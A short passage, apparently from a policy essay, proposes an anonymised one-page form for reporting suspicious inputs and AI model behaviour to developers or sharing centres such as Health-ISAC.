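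A developer could easily raise these odds by supplying a one-page form with fields for the suspicious text or file fingerprint, the model version, the dates and what the model did, but no space for names or projects. The security officer could approve the form's design in advance and would then have much less to check during an incident. A ministry that does not trust the developer could send the form to a government sharing centre, and a hospital could send it to Health-ISAC, which could pass on the warning without identifying the hospital.
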